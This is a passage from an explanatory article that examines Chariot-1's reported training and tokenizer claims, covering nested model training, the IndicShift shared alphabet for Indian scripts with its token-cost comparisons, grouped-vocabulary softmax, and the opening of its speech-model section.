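Nesting and distillation also combine well. In a stack, the largest model's predictions are already available at every step, so Godey and Artzi used them to teach the smaller models. Each small model got 30% of its training signal from the largest model and 70% from the text. They found this crucial to the small models' quality.

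A very large model can be a poor teacher for a very small one. Verma, Hsieh and colleagues put a medium-sized "teaching assistant" between the two in *Matryoshka Model Learning for Improved Elastic Student Models* (2025). The assistant is a larger version of the small model, and developers can extract several small models from it after one training run. Chariot's 1.7-billion-parameter model could in principle serve as the assistant for the 745-million-parameter one, but nothing in the launch coverage suggests that it did.

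Pruning starts from a trained large model. The developer estimates which neurons, attention parts or layers matter least, removes them, and trains the remaining model further to recover lost quality. This needs far less text than training from scratch, but each new size usually needs its own additional training, and the resulting models no longer share parameters.

NVIDIA's Nemotron Elastic method combines all three ideas. In *Nemotron Elastic*, Taghibakhshi, Sreenivas, Muralidharan and colleagues (2025) took a finished reasoning model with 12 billion parameters, ranked its parts by importance and trained it on another 110 billion tokens so that it also contained models with 9 billion and 6 billion parameters. They report that this took over 360 times less training than building the family from scratch and about 7 times less than the best compression methods, and that the models matched or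 beat comparable ones in accuracy. NVIDIA's follow-up, *Star Elastic* (2026), extends the method to mixture-of-experts models, the type Chariot uses.

NVIDIA's 360-fold saving and Chariot's 62% count different things. NVIDIA's method starts from a model that has already been trained, so its 110 billion tokens cover only the smaller sizes. Chariot's figure includes training the largest model, which accounts for most of the total. A method that trains the largest model in full can save at most the training needed for the smaller ones, which is 38% of the total for Chariot's sizes.

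Chariot's developer could also have used NVIDIA's approach, training the 10.7-billion-parameter model from scratch and then nesting the smaller ones in it with a short second run. If the second run used 110 billion tokens, compared with two trillion for the first, it would add only about 5% to the computation needed to train the largest model, even if every token passed through that model. The largest model could also be trained without compromises for the smaller ones. Nesting from the beginning therefore saves little computation over this alternative, and the choice between them depends more on whether it produces better small models.

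Nesting also has an advantage over separate distilled or pruned models in speculative decoding, where a small model quickly drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass, keeping those that match its own predictions. This saves time only if drafting is fast and the two models' predictions usually match. When Godey and Artzi paired separate models of 500 million and 3 billion parameters, drafting slowed the large model down. Their nested pair ran 20% to 40% faster than the nested 3-billion-parameter model alone, because the large model could reuse computation from the drafting step. If Chariot's models are nested, its 745-million-parameter model could speed up the largest one in the same way, without needing extra memory for its parameters.

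## IndicShift: one alphabet for twelve Indian scripts

IndicShift gives matching letters from different Indian scripts the same code, so a model can treat the Hindi and Bengali spellings of a word as one string. The significance of the reported reduction in tokens depends on which tokenizer Chariot compared IndicShift with, because tokenizers differ greatly in how many tokens they use for Indian text.

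### What Indian text costs in tokens

*The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam, 2026) counts the tokens in 2,009 English sentences and their translations into Indian languages. For each tokenizer, it divides each language's total by the English total, so a ratio of 2 means that the same content takes twice as many tokens as in English. The ratios for Chariot's ten speech languages are below, with an average calculated from them.

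| Language | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | Sarvam-30B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hindi | 4.78 | 1.57 | 1.31 |
| Bengali | 5.90 | 1.72 | 1.21 |
| Gujarati | 7.67 | 1.79 | 1.49 |
| Marathi | 5.04 | 1.82 | 1.39 |
| Telugu | 8.32 | 1.94 | 1.46 |
| Malayalam | 8.94 | 1.95 | 1.62 |
| Tamil | 7.63 | 1.98 | 1.47 |
| Kannada | 8.87 | 1.98 | 1.52 |
| Punjabi | 7.92 | 2.62 | 1.54 |
| Odia | 12.48 | 5.01 | 1.43 |
| Average | 7.76 | 2.24 | 1.44 |

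GPT-4 uses OpenAI's cl100k_base tokenizer, while GPT-4o and later OpenAI models, including GPT-5, use the newer o200k_base. The newer tokenizer has twice as many vocabulary entries and needs 71% fewer tokens on average for these ten languages. Odia remains an outlier, needing almost three times as many tokens as Bengali. The tokenizer of Sarvam AI's Sarvam-30B needs about the same number of tokens for each of the ten languages.

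The extra cost arises partly because a tokenizer with few entries for an Indian script splits that script's letters into single bytes. *Efficiency Measured in English* (2026) found that 93.6% of the tokens produced on Odia by the tokenizer of TinyLlama, a small open model, carried no lexical content. Developers can easily overlook this because they usually check for tokenizer failures by counting "unknown" markers, which stand for characters that a tokenizer can't represent. TinyLlama's count was zero because its tokenizer can represent any character by falling back to bytes. Training then goes ahead without warning on text that has become about 17 times longer.

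A less obvious cause is the rule that many tokenizers use to split text into words before looking them up in the vocabulary. In most Indian scripts, a vowel that follows a consonant is written as a sign attached to that consonant. Unicode, the standard that assigns numbers to the characters of the world's scripts, classes these signs as marks rather than letters. A rule that accepts only letters therefore breaks words in the middle. It splits किताब (*kitāb*, "book") before each of its two vowel signs, so the word takes at least three tokens no matter how many Hindi entries the vocabulary has.

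*Merge-Based Vocabulary Extension Stalls at the Pre-Tokenizer* (2026) measured the effect of the letters-only rule by adding up to 32,000 entries for one language at a time to the tokenizer of Meta's Llama 3. With the rule in place, Tamil fell from 7.65 times the English token count to 2.67 times. With a corrected rule, it fell to 1.02 times. Hindi fell from 2.52 to only 2.38 under the old rule, but to 1.17 under the corrected one.

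Arimbur and colleagues also estimated the monthly cost in rupees of a hypothetical customer-support bot that handles 100,000 chats a month. At November 2026 list prices, GPT-4o would cost about 57,000 in English, 89,000 in Hindi and 284,000 in Odia. Sarvam AI's larger model, Sarvam 105B, would cost 3,600 in English and 5,100 in Odia. Much of the difference between the two models comes from Sarvam AI's lower price per token, so a business choosing between them has reason to compare token prices as well as tokenizers.

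### How one alphabet can stand in for many

Most Indian scripts descend from Brahmi, which was in use by the third century BCE. Their letters came to look different over the centuries, but the set of letters and the way vowels attach to consonants stayed much the same.

Indian engineers took advantage of this long before language models existed. A committee under the Department of Electronics, a forerunner of MeitY, developed a standard called ISCII between 1986 and 1988. According to the Unicode Consortium's *Indic Scripts and Languages*, ISCII used a special sequence of codes to indicate which Indian script the codes after it represented. Matching letters could then have the same code in every script. IndicShift uses essentially the same idea for a different purpose.

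Unicode gave each script its own block of codes, so it needs no such announcements. But it based the letter codes on ISCII, so matching letters still have the same position in each block. The letter *ka* is U+0915 in Devanagari, U+0995 in Bengali and U+0C15 in Telugu. The three blocks start at U+0900, U+0980 and U+0C00, so *ka* is at position 15 in each (in base 16, like the codes).

The word for "city" shows how a converter could use this:

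| Language | Word | Codes | Positions in the block | Shared letters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hindi | नगर | 0928, 0917, 0930 | 28, 17, 30 | NA-GA-RA |
| Bengali | নগর | 09A8, 0997, 09B0 | 28, 17, 30 | NA-GA-RA |
| Telugu | నగరం | 0C28, 0C17, 0C30, 0C02 | 28, 17, 30, 02 | NA-GA-RA-M |

One vocabulary entry for NA-GA-RA can now serve all three languages. The model can also apply what it learns about cities from Hindi text to Bengali, because training on either language adjusts the same parameters. Telugu's extra ending would require one more token or a longer entry.

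This kinship is partly visible in the raw bytes. In UTF-8, the three versions of *na* are E0 A4 A8, E0 A6 A8 and E0 B0 A8, so the first and last bytes match. A model that read single bytes could learn this pattern. Ordinary tokenizers hide it by joining the bytes into whole characters and words.

To turn shared letters back into readable text, the program adds the start of the right block to each position. NA-GA-RA could come out as नगर or নগর, so something has to record the script. A single marker at the start of a page would add almost nothing to the token count, but a marker on every word would raise a text from 1.5 tokens per word to 2.5. Text that switches between scripts needs a marker at each switch. IANS and Free Press Journal do not explain in their launch coverage how IndicShift keeps track of the script.

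Chariot's alphabet has 350 letters, which suggests that it does more than line up the blocks. Each block has 128 positions, so overlaying them would give at most 128 letters. Each of Chariot's letters stands for an average of 2.9 of the 1,012 characters, but some letters probably cover many scripts and others only one. For example, if 60 basic letters each covered ten scripts, they would account for 600 characters. The other 290 letters would share the remaining 412, and most of them would belong to a single script.

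The official statement, as IANS reported it, doesn't list the twelve scripts. They are probably those of India's 22 scheduled languages, the ones listed in the Eighth Schedule of its constitution. Those languages use twelve scripts, according to the developer vivekvar in *indictok-256k*. The twelve would be the nine scripts of Chariot's speech languages, plus Perso-Arabic for Urdu, Ol Chiki for Santali, and Meetei Mayek for Manipuri.

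The character count fits this list fairly well. Unicode has about 870 characters in the blocks for the nine scripts, 48 for Ol Chiki and 56 in the main block for Meetei Mayek. That leaves about 40, roughly the size of the Urdu alphabet. The match could be a coincidence, since Chariot may have left out rare characters or chosen other scripts descended from Brahmi, such as Sinhala.

### Earlier models that turned everything into Devanagari

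Other developers had already trained models on Indian text in a single script. In 2021, AI4Bharat, a research group at IIT Madras, released IndicTrans, a system for translating between English and 11 Indian languages. The group converted all the Indian text to Devanagari before training the system. Later that year, AI4Bharat and its partners did the same for IndicBART, a model that developers could adapt to tasks such as translation and summarisation.

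IndicBART, with 244 million parameters, performed about as well as Facebook's multilingual model mBART-50, which has 611 million. IndicBART's developers partly credited the shared script. Studies of other related languages have also mostly found gains from converting them to one script, although some results were less clear.

Hindi and Marathi need no conversion if Devanagari is the shared script. But Devanagari lacks everyday equivalents for some letters in other scripts. Telugu and Kannada, for example, have separate letters for short and long *e*, while Hindi has only one *e*. A converter has to merge the two or use rare Devanagari characters meant mainly for transcribing other languages. A purpose-built alphabet can give each its own letter, which may be one reason Chariot's has 350.

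Restoring the right script is also harder for Chariot-1 than for a translation system. Someone using IndicTrans specifies the target language, which determines the script to restore. A general language model may have to answer a question in Tamil and include a quotation in Hindi, so it has to select the script itself. If it produces the wrong marker, the reader gets the right words in a script they may not be able to read.

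### Letters and words that don't line up

Tamil is probably the hardest of Chariot's ten languages to fit into a shared alphabet. It uses one letter, க, where Hindi has four (*ka*, *kha*, *ga* and *gha*). The Tamil word for "city", நகரம் (*nagaram*), starts NA-KA-RA and doesn't match the Hindi NA-GA-RA. Merging *ka* and *ga* in every language would create the match, but then the program couldn't determine which letter to restore in Hindi. Chariot more likely keeps them separate, even though Tamil then shares fewer vocabulary entries.

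When generating Tamil, the model might produce a word containing the shared letter GA, perhaps because it learned the word from Telugu. Tamil has no character for GA, so the program would have to block the letter or substitute க.

Urdu would benefit a lot from sharing an alphabet with Hindi because the two languages have most of their everyday words in common, but their spellings don't match well. Urdu usually leaves out short vowels, so *kitāb* is k-t-ā-b in Urdu and k-i-t-ā-b in Hindi. Urdu also has four letters for the sound *z*, where Hindi has one. Supplying the missing vowel or choosing among the four letters takes a dictionary or a trained model, because a table of matching letters can't do either.

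Santali has the opposite problem. Its script, Ol Chiki, was invented in the twentieth century and has a letter for each vowel, so a converter could match many of its letters to shared ones. But Santali belongs to a different language family from Hindi and Tamil, and few of its words would match theirs. A familiar alphabet may help little in such a case. Mizo is written in Latin letters, which every tokenizer handles well, yet it takes 1.8 to 2.1 times as many tokens as English on all nine tokenizers that Arimbur and colleagues tested, because they were trained on little Mizo text.

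Some words share a spelling but differ in meaning. *Shiksha* means "education" in Hindi (शिक्षा) and Bengali (শিক্ষা), but "punishment" in Marathi (शिक्षा). In a shared alphabet, all three are identical. Hindi and Marathi already have this ambiguity because they share a script, and models use the surrounding words to tell the meanings apart. A shared alphabet makes the ambiguity more common, because the Bengali script no longer rules out the Marathi meaning. A script marker restores that information for Bengali, but can't separate Hindi from Marathi. The risk of confusion is greatest in very short inputs, such as a one-word search.

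IndicShift also leaves out Indian languages written in Latin letters, unless Chariot has added another step for them. A large share of Indian users type this way, often mixing in English words. Converting this text would save few tokens, since GPT-4o's tokenizer uses only 1.28 times as many tokens for Hinglish (Hindi typed this way) as for English, and Sarvam-30B's uses 1.20 times as many. But without conversion, the model has to learn from examples that "nagar" and NA-GA-RA are the same word, because the two strings have no letters in common.

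Focusing a tokenizer on Indian scripts can make it use more tokens for Latin text. Sarvam-1, an earlier Sarvam AI tokenizer, has the lowest ratio of the nine for Hindi in Devanagari, at 1.14, but the highest for Hinglish, at 1.49. It has only about 68,000 vocabulary entries, and those for Indian scripts leave less room for Latin text. Sharing entries between Indian scripts could free some of that room.

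### What "up to 2.5 times fewer" probably means

IANS reported that the ministry compared IndicShift with "OpenAI's GPT tokeniser", without saying which one. It was very likely the newer o200k_base. If the baseline was cl100k_base, and 2.5 times was the largest saving for any language, then with IndicShift Malayalam would still take at least 3.6 times as many tokens as English, and Odia at least 5.0 times. The free o200k_base does nearly twice as well on Malayalam and equally well on Odia, so Chariot would have had little reason to publicise that result.

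With o200k_base as the baseline, the saving of "up to" 2.5 times probably doesn't apply to every language. If it did, Hindi would take 0.63 tokens for each English token and Bengali 0.69. No tokenizer in the study by Arimbur and colleagues comes close to these ratios. In the Llama 3 experiment, adding 32,000 entries for a single language brought Bengali down only to 1.01. A tokenizer could go lower by giving whole phrases their own tokens, but the launch coverage doesn't mention this.

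The 2.5-fold figure more likely comes from a language that OpenAI's tokenizer encodes inefficiently, and Odia is the best candidate. OpenAI's tokenizer uses 5.0 Odia tokens per English token, which a 2.5-fold reduction would lower to 2.0. Sarvam-30B's tokenizer uses 1.4, a reduction of about 3.5 times, but its reduction for Hindi is only about 1.2 times. IndicShift's typical reduction is probably also well below its maximum.

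Chariot may not have tested Santali. The language takes 13.7 times as many tokens as English with o200k_base, which suggests that the tokenizer breaks most Ol Chiki letters into bytes. Giving each letter its own token would cut the token count almost threefold by itself, so Chariot's maximum reduction should have been higher than 2.5 times if it had included Santali.

All of these estimates depend on Chariot's test sentences being similar to those of Arimbur and colleagues. IndicShift is open source, so other developers can check the estimates by running it on the same public sentences in each language.

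### What the 5% to 8% improvement measures

The reported performance gain matters more than the token count because users care about the quality of answers. IANS doesn't say which tests showed the gain or how Chariot calculated the percentage. If a model without IndicShift scored 50% on a test, an 8% improvement could mean a score of 54% or 58%.

The phrase "on the same compute" also leaves two explanations open. The shared alphabet may let the model apply what it learned in one language to another, or the model may process more text. Any compact tokenizer would bring the second benefit, even one that kept the scripts separate.

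To separate the two explanations, Chariot would have to train a second model of the same size with an equally compact tokenizer on unchanged scripts. If IndicShift still did better, the shared letters would explain the gain. Results for each language would also help, because learning across languages should benefit Odia, which has little text, more than Hindi, which has a lot. Equal gains in both would suggest that the improvement comes from the compact tokenizer.

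Arimbur and colleagues cite earlier research that found fewer tokens alone do not make a model better, and they draw no conclusions about quality from their own counts. A reported gain of 5% to 8% is therefore useful evidence alongside the 2.5 figure, though its source is unclear.

The ministry's statement that performance in English and code held up is easy to believe. IndicShift doesn't need to change Latin letters, and a shared alphabet can free up space in the vocabulary for English words and common strings of code. For example, a Sanskrit-derived word that appears in all nine scripts might need one or two entries instead of nine.

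### Better tokenizers for the scripts as they are

Developers can remove most of the extra tokens without converting any text, often just by including the missing languages when they build the vocabulary. *BHARATI* (2026) describes a tokenizer whose second version had no training text in Telugu, Kannada or Malayalam and needed 20.5 tokens for an average Malayalam word. After its developers added text in all three, the average across seven languages fell from about 10.6 tokens per word to 1.90.

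Editing an existing vocabulary can also work. *BrahmicTokenizer-131K* (2026) presents an Indian-language replacement for o200k_base with about 131,000 entries. On a large collection of Indian text, the new tokenizer used 26.7% fewer tokens than that of Mistral-Nemo, a French-American model with a vocabulary of the same size. The saving ranged from 16% for Tamil to 77% for Odia. Mistral-Nemo's vocabulary had no entries in the Odia script, and *BrahmicTokenizer-131K* added 725. English text takes practically the same number of tokens as with o200k_base.

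MUTANT-Indic goes further by letting one token cover several words. The tokenizer, first presented in *IndicSuperTokenizer* (2025), handles English, 22 Indian languages and code. Its developers report tokens-per-word scores 39.5% better than the tokenizer of Meta's Llama 4 and 18% better than that of Sutra, the previous leader. Unlike IndicShift, which makes languages look alike, MUTANT-Indic adapts to each one with separate rules for splitting text.

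These percentages can't be ranked because each has a different baseline. IndicShift's best case is a 60% reduction from OpenAI's tokenizer, while MUTANT-Indic's 39.5% is an average improvement over a different tokenizer. Competitors are also setting new records quickly. vivekvar reports that indictok-256k beats Sarvam-30B by 14% on average, and in *Building a State-of-the-Art Indic Tokenizer for Nemotron 3 Nano*, Gnani.ai claims the best results on Tamil and Telugu.

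Where a tokenizer cuts a word may matter as well as how often. Many Indian words consist of a stem and one or more endings, and a model may learn more easily if the tokens match those parts. Arimbur and colleagues checked where tokenizers cut Hindi and Marathi words. Only 34% of Sarvam-30B's cuts inside words fell between meaningful parts, compared with 20% in Hindi and 28% in Marathi for GPT-4o. A shared alphabet doesn't solve this problem, though it should make endings that occur in several languages easier to find.

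Some researchers want to replace the fixed vocabulary with a part of the model that learns where to divide the text. *AdaptTok-Indic* (2026) applies this approach to Indian scripts. Its developers trained the system on Bengali and Hindi and also tested it on Gujarati, Tamil and Telugu, which were not in the training data.

IndicShift's main advantage over these alternatives is probably that it needs fewer vocabulary entries. Sarvam-30B relies on a vocabulary of about 262,000 entries for its good results across so many languages, and a model must store a row of numbers for each entry. At 1,024 numbers per row, a plausible width for a small model, the table would take up 268 million parameters, or 36% of the 745 million in Chariot's smallest model. If shared letters let Chariot halve the vocabulary, that would free 134 million parameters for the rest of the model.

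## Mixture of Vocabularies: scoring part of the vocabulary

A large vocabulary takes up memory. It also slows training because a language model normally scores every entry each time it predicts a token. Chariot uses Mixture of Vocabularies to avoid most of that scoring. The method divides the vocabulary into 11 groups and scores only the relevant one, according to Rodríguez Delis and Faisal. The IndiaAI Mission says the method makes training 38% faster, but Webindia123 reports this figure without saying what Chariot compared the method with.

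### What the last step of a language model costs

By the time a text has passed through all of a model's layers, the model has turned it into a list of numbers called the hidden state. The length of the list is the model's width. The last step, the output layer, has another list of the same length for each vocabulary entry. The model multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results, which gives that entry's score. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

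*P*(*w*) = exp(*z*_w) / Σ exp(*z*_v)

Here *z*_w is the score of entry *w*, and the sum runs over every entry *v* in the vocabulary. For example, suppose the vocabulary contains only "ripe", "sweet" and "late", and the text is "The mango is". If the scores are 3, 2 and 0, their exponentials are 20.1, 7.4 and 1, which add up to 28.5. Dividing each by this sum gives probabilities of about 71%, 26% and 3.5%.

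The sum takes the most computation, because a model can't give "ripe" a probability without also scoring every other entry, including those in scripts the sentence doesn't use. *Exploring the Limits of Language Modeling* (2016), which dealt with a vocabulary of about a million words, describes this as prohibitively slow in training, even on GPUs.

The number of parameters in the output layer is the width of the hidden state times the number of vocabulary entries. The launch coverage doesn't give these values for Chariot. If the width were 2,560 and the vocabulary had 256,000 entries, the layer would have about 655 million parameters, or 16% of the 4 billion that the largest model uses per token.

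The share is larger in smaller models. Doubling the width doubles the output layer but roughly quadruples the parameters in each of the other layers, and wider models usually have more layers too. *The Ups and Downs of Large Language Model Inference* (2023) likewise found that vocabulary tables make up a smaller part of larger models. With plausible widths for Chariot's three sizes, and assuming that the two smaller models are dense, the shares would be:

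| Model | Assumed width | Output layer | Share of active parameters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10.7 billion (4 billion active) | 2,560 | 655 million | 16% |
| 1.7 billion | 2,048 | 524 million | 31% |
| 745 million | 1,024 | 262 million | 35% |

Training also needs memory for the scores. If a chip processes 8,000 tokens at once, it produces about 2 billion scores, which take 4.1 GB at two bytes each. Scoring only one of 11 groups would cut that to less than 0.4 GB, and the chip could use the freed memory to process more text at a time. *LLM Vocabulary Compression for Low-Compute Environments* (2024) divides the vocabulary into groups to avoid storing the full table of scores during training.

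### How the groups avoid most of the work

The standard way to score one group without losing track of the others is to split each prediction into two steps:

*P*(token) = *P*(group) × *P*(token given group)

Suppose a Hindi speaker has typed *mujhe ek nayā* ("I need a new"), and the groups correspond to languages. The model might give the Hindi group 60%, the English group 35% and the other nine groups 5% between them. The most likely word in the Hindi group is *ghar* ("house"), with 15%, and in the English group it is "phone", with 50%. Multiplying each group's probability by the word's probability within it gives 0.60 × 0.15 = 9% for *ghar* and 0.35 × 0.50 = 17.5% for "phone".

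During training, the next token is already given, so its group is too. With 11 equal groups, the program calculates 11 group scores and about 23,300 token scores, instead of 256,000.

When the model generates text, the next token isn't known in advance, so the amount of scoring depends on how the program chooses it. Chatbots usually draw a token at random in proportion to the probabilities. A program can do this exactly by drawing a group first and then a token from that group, so it scores only one group. Finding the single most likely token can take more work. In the example, the program scores the Hindi group first and finds no token above 9%. The English group has 35%, so it might contain a more likely token, and the program has to score it too. It can then stop, because no token in the other nine groups can have more than 5%.

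A program that simply committed to the likeliest group would save that extra work, but it would answer *ghar* and never consider "phone".

It isn't clear which approach Chariot uses, or whether its model predicts the group at all. The program could instead choose the group based on the language of the text, for example by scoring only Tamil entries throughout a Tamil document. Rodríguez Delis and Faisal both describe scoring "only the relevant" group, which fits either design.

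The developer probably chose 11 groups for a reason beyond speed, most obviously that Chariot-1 covers 11 languages, counting English. The number of scores is lowest when there are about as many groups as entries in each group. For 256,000 entries, that means about 506 groups of 506, or some 1,000 scores per token. Eleven groups need 23 times as many. This is weak evidence, however, because 11 groups already remove 91% of the scoring, and using hundreds could remove only the remaining 9%.

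### What 38% faster training implies

A model that trains 1.38 times as fast needs 72.5% of the original time, a saving of 27.5%. If the 11 groups are equal in size and the program skips ten elevenths of the scoring, scoring originally took about 30% of the training time (27.5% × 11/10). This share is calculated from the speed figure; Chariot hasn't reported it. If "38 per cent faster" instead meant 38% less time, scoring would have taken about 42%.

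Even 30% is nearly twice the 16% estimated for the largest model. The gap would close if the gain was measured on a smaller model, or on the nested run that produced all three sizes. The best guess for Chariot's design is a stacked run, in which the sizes share layers but each has its own output layer. With the assumed widths, the largest model has 3.34 billion active parameters outside its output layer, and the three output layers add 1.44 billion.

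| Training run | Scoring as a share of computation | Gain in speed from 11 equal groups |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10.7 billion alone | 16% | 18% |
| 1.7 billion alone | 31% | 39% |
| 745 million alone | 35% | 47% |
| All three in one stack | 30% | 38% |

The exact match in the last row is partly luck, since the gain for the stack would be only 18% with a vocabulary of 128,000 entries. But 256,000 is a realistic size for a model with so many languages, close to the 262,000 of Sarvam-30B, so the table makes the reported figure believable for a nested run.

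Unequal groups would reduce the gain. Suppose English has 40% of the entries and makes up half of the training text, while ten Indian languages share the rest of both equally. The program would then score 23% of the vocabulary on average, compared with 9% for equal groups. It could save 27.5% of the time only if scoring the full vocabulary had taken up 36% of it.

Running time also depends on more than the amount of arithmetic. *Strategies for Training Large Vocabulary Neural Language Models* (2015) notes that GPUs of the time handled tables with dimensions in the thousands well but became less efficient above 10,000, which would make a full vocabulary slower than its parameter count suggests. Newer chips are more efficient with large tables. A developer can also avoid the 4.1 GB table without groups by scoring the full vocabulary in small batches and discarding the scores along the way.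 The 38% would be less impressive if Chariot's comparison model didn't do this.

The launch reports give the speed but no measure of quality, so they don't show whether the grouped model learns as much from each token. An ordinary model learns to lower the scores of all the wrong entries in the vocabulary, while a grouped model lowers only those in the right group and relies on the group prediction for the rest. If the grouped model needed 5% more text to predict equally well, the real gain would fall from 38% to about 31%.

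### Earlier ways to avoid scoring every word

The two-step formula dates back to at least 2001, when Joshua Goodman of Microsoft Research used it to speed up an older type of statistical language model. One model predicted a word's class, and another predicted the word within that class. Training became up to 35 times as fast, and predictions usually improved slightly. Almost all the computation in those models depended on the number of possible words, so the saving was far greater than it could be for Chariot, which has billions of other parameters to train.

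Other researchers divided the groups into smaller groups, and so on down to single words. With two branches at each step, 18 choices are enough to pick one of 256,000 entries. This method is called hierarchical softmax. *Fast and Simple Mixture of Softmaxes with BPE and Hybrid-LightRNN* (2018) traces it from a 2005 version by Morin and Bengio, who built their tree from a database of word meanings, to a 2009 version by Mnih and Hinton, who had a program learn the tree. The paper says hierarchical softmax saves time and memory in training but still needs the whole vocabulary in testing. This is true when testing requires the probability of every word, but not when a program only draws one token.

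Grave, Joulin and colleagues (2016), in *Efficient softmax approximation for GPUs*, grouped words by frequency instead of meaning. Their adaptive softmax saves computation because a few words make up most of any text. Suppose the 16,000 most common entries cover 80% of the tokens. The program always scores those entries, but scores the other 240,000 only for the remaining 20% of tokens. On average it scores 64,000 entries, a quarter of the vocabulary. The researchers chose the group sizes to minimise the expected computing time on real GPUs, and accuracy stayed close to that of a full softmax on two standard collections of text. Eleven such groups would also fit the description of Chariot's method, except that "relevant" is an odd word for a group of rare tokens.

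These methods became less necessary as tokenizers replaced vocabularies of up to a million whole words with tens of thousands of word parts. Multilingual models then made vocabularies large again.

*Improving Multilingual Models with Language-Clustered Vocabularies*, a 2020 paper by Google researchers, describes a program that groups languages to improve quality. It sorts them into clusters, builds a separate vocabulary for each cluster and combines the results. Related languages can share word parts, and a language with little text doesn't have to compete with English for entries. Scores rose by 2.9 points on a question-answering test and by 2.1% on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. The combined vocabulary is still one list, so the method doesn't reduce the number of entries the model has to score, but it is a sensible way to decide which entries belong together.

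CINO, a 2022 model for Chinese and minority languages of China such as Tibetan and Uyghur, is the closest precedent for inferring the group from the text. During training it scored only the vocabulary of the text's own language, which saved about 10% of the training time, compared with the 27.5% implied for Chariot. CINO's task was also easier, because it learns to fill in hidden words in existing sentences, for uses such as sorting documents, and never has to predict which language comes next.

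*LLM Vocabulary Compression for Low-Compute Environments* is the closest precedent for predicting the group. A small table of parameters, with one column per group, turns the hidden state into a score for each group, as a router scores the experts in a mixture of experts. The groups are consecutive stretches of the vocabulary list, so two groups would be the first and second halves of the list. Each group also has its own parameters for scaling and shifting. This design would have worked for Chariot whatever its groups were.

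### Mixed sentences, names and numbers

Code-mixing, or switching languages within a sentence, is prevalent among Indian users, according to *The Art of Breaking Words* (2025). For example, मैंने laptop order किया ("I ordered a laptop") switches from Hindi to English and back within four words.

A model that predicts the group for each token can follow these switches by computing 11 extra scores. A program that fixes the group for a whole document can't follow them, because it gives words outside that group zero probability. If it scores only Hindi entries, for example, then during training it must either skip "laptop" or let the model learn that Hindi speakers never say it.

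*The Ups and Downs of Large Language Model Inference* reports the effect of removing vocabulary entries from finished models according to script, to save memory. Quality stayed about the same for languages that use Latin letters but fell for languages that need code-mixing. Keeping the entries that occurred in a large sample of the language's text changed the output less but also saved less memory. Chariot's model had groups during training and could adapt to them, so it might do better than a model whose entries were removed after training.

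Numbers, punctuation, web addresses and company names occur in every language. One way to handle them is to give every group its own copy. This takes little space, since 1,000 shared entries would add only 10,000 to the vocabulary, but the model has to learn the digit 7 eleven times, once for each group. Another way is to put the shared entries in one group. This avoids the copies, but the model has to change groups whenever a price or date comes up.

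The developer can also have the program always score the shared entries alongside the chosen group. This is the safest choice for mixed text but reduces the saving. If a fifth of the vocabulary were shared, the program would score 27% of the entries at each step. That reduction would produce Chariot's reported gain only if scoring had taken up 38% of the original training time.

Choosing the wrong group is worse than choosing a slightly wrong word, because every token in the wrong group may be unsuitable. The risk also grows with the length of the answer. If a model picks a suitable group 99.9% of the time, an answer of 500 tokens has a 39% chance of at least one bad choice. At 99.99%, the chance falls to 5%. Ordinary models can also slip into the wrong language, but grouping concentrates the risk in one decision, which developers can test directly by counting unwanted switches in each language.

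### Fitting the groups to a shared alphabet

IndicShift and Mixture of Vocabularies seem to conflict. The shared alphabet lets Hindi and Bengali use the same vocabulary entry for "city", but dividing the vocabulary by language would put the two words in different groups. If each group had its own entry for the word, with its own parameters, the output layer would lose much of the benefit of sharing.

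Overlapping groups would solve this. Each language would have a list of the entries it uses, and NA-GA-RA would appear on several lists but have only one row of parameters. But the lists would have to be longer. If a third of a 256,000-entry vocabulary served all ten Indian languages, each of their lists would have at least 85,000 entries, and the program could skip at most two thirds of the scoring. Rodríguez Delis and Faisal describe a vocabulary split into groups, which suggests that the groups don't overlap, though a short news report may not be precise.

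Chariot might group its vocabulary entries by something other than language, such as frequency or subject. Hindi and Bengali words would then share groups, and the match between 11 groups and 11 languages would be a coincidence.

Language groups could, however, help IndicShift by indicating which script to restore. NA-GA-RA would become নগর if it came from the Bengali group and नगर if it came from the Hindi group, without a separate marker. This would be a good reason to combine the two methods, but nothing in the launch coverage confirms it.

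The shared alphabet also affects how much computation grouping saves. If a model needs fewer entries because of the shared alphabet, the output layer is smaller and grouping saves less. But grouping also means that extra entries take little computation to score, so Chariot could have had a larger vocabulary with more whole words. Memory would then limit the vocabulary's size, especially on a phone, because the device still has to store all 11 groups.

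### Whether the two speed gains multiply

The 38% gain can be combined with the 62% reported for Nested Training only if Chariot measured one gain with the other method already in use and the other gain without it. Combined, they would mean that Chariot trained its models about 2.24 times as fast as with ordinary methods (1.38 × 1.62). IANS reports that the baseline for the 62% was three separate runs, but doesn't say whether those runs used grouped vocabularies.

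The assumed sizes show why this matters. The figures below are relative amounts of computation per token, with one unit for each billion active parameters:

| | Full vocabulary | One of 11 groups |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three separate runs | 6.45 | 5.13 |
| One nested run | 4.79 | 3.48 |

Using both methods reduces the total from 6.45 to 3.48, a gain of 85%. Grouping gives a gain of 26% in separate runs but 38% in a nested run, because the nested run has three output layers for only one set of shared layers. Nesting gives a gain of 35% with a full vocabulary and 48% with groups, because grouping reduces the computation needed for the extra output layers. Multiplying the two larger gains overstates the combined gain at 103%, while multiplying the two smaller ones understates it at 69%.

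Neither estimate for nesting reaches the reported 62%. Grouping means the separate runs need less compute too, so Mixture of Vocabularies doesn't fully explain why the 62% is so close to its theoretical maximum. The figure looks more like a comparison of parameter counts that leaves out the extra output layers. In that case, multiplying it by a measured 38% would mix two kinds of figure.

The difference is modest in GPU hours. Training the three sizes separately on two trillion tokens would take roughly 53,000 hours by the earlier estimate. A combined speed-up of 2.24 times would cut that to about 24,000, and 1.85 times to about 29,000. Unlike three separate runs, either would fit within the 39,000 hours allocated to the average IndiaAI Mission project.

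## The speech models

Chariot has made its most direct claims about quality for its speech models. It reports that Chariot-1 TTS scored above 97% on a public pronunciation test, and that Chariot-1-ASR Realtime, the live speech recogniser it released in October, produces more accurate transcripts than Google and ElevenLabs.

### How a language model can process sound

A digital recording is a series of numbers that represent changes in air pressure, often 24,000 per second for speech. A language model can't sensibly predict these one at a time, because a few seconds of sound would fill the space it has for text. Developers therefore train a separate program, an audio codec, to compress the sound into far fewer units.

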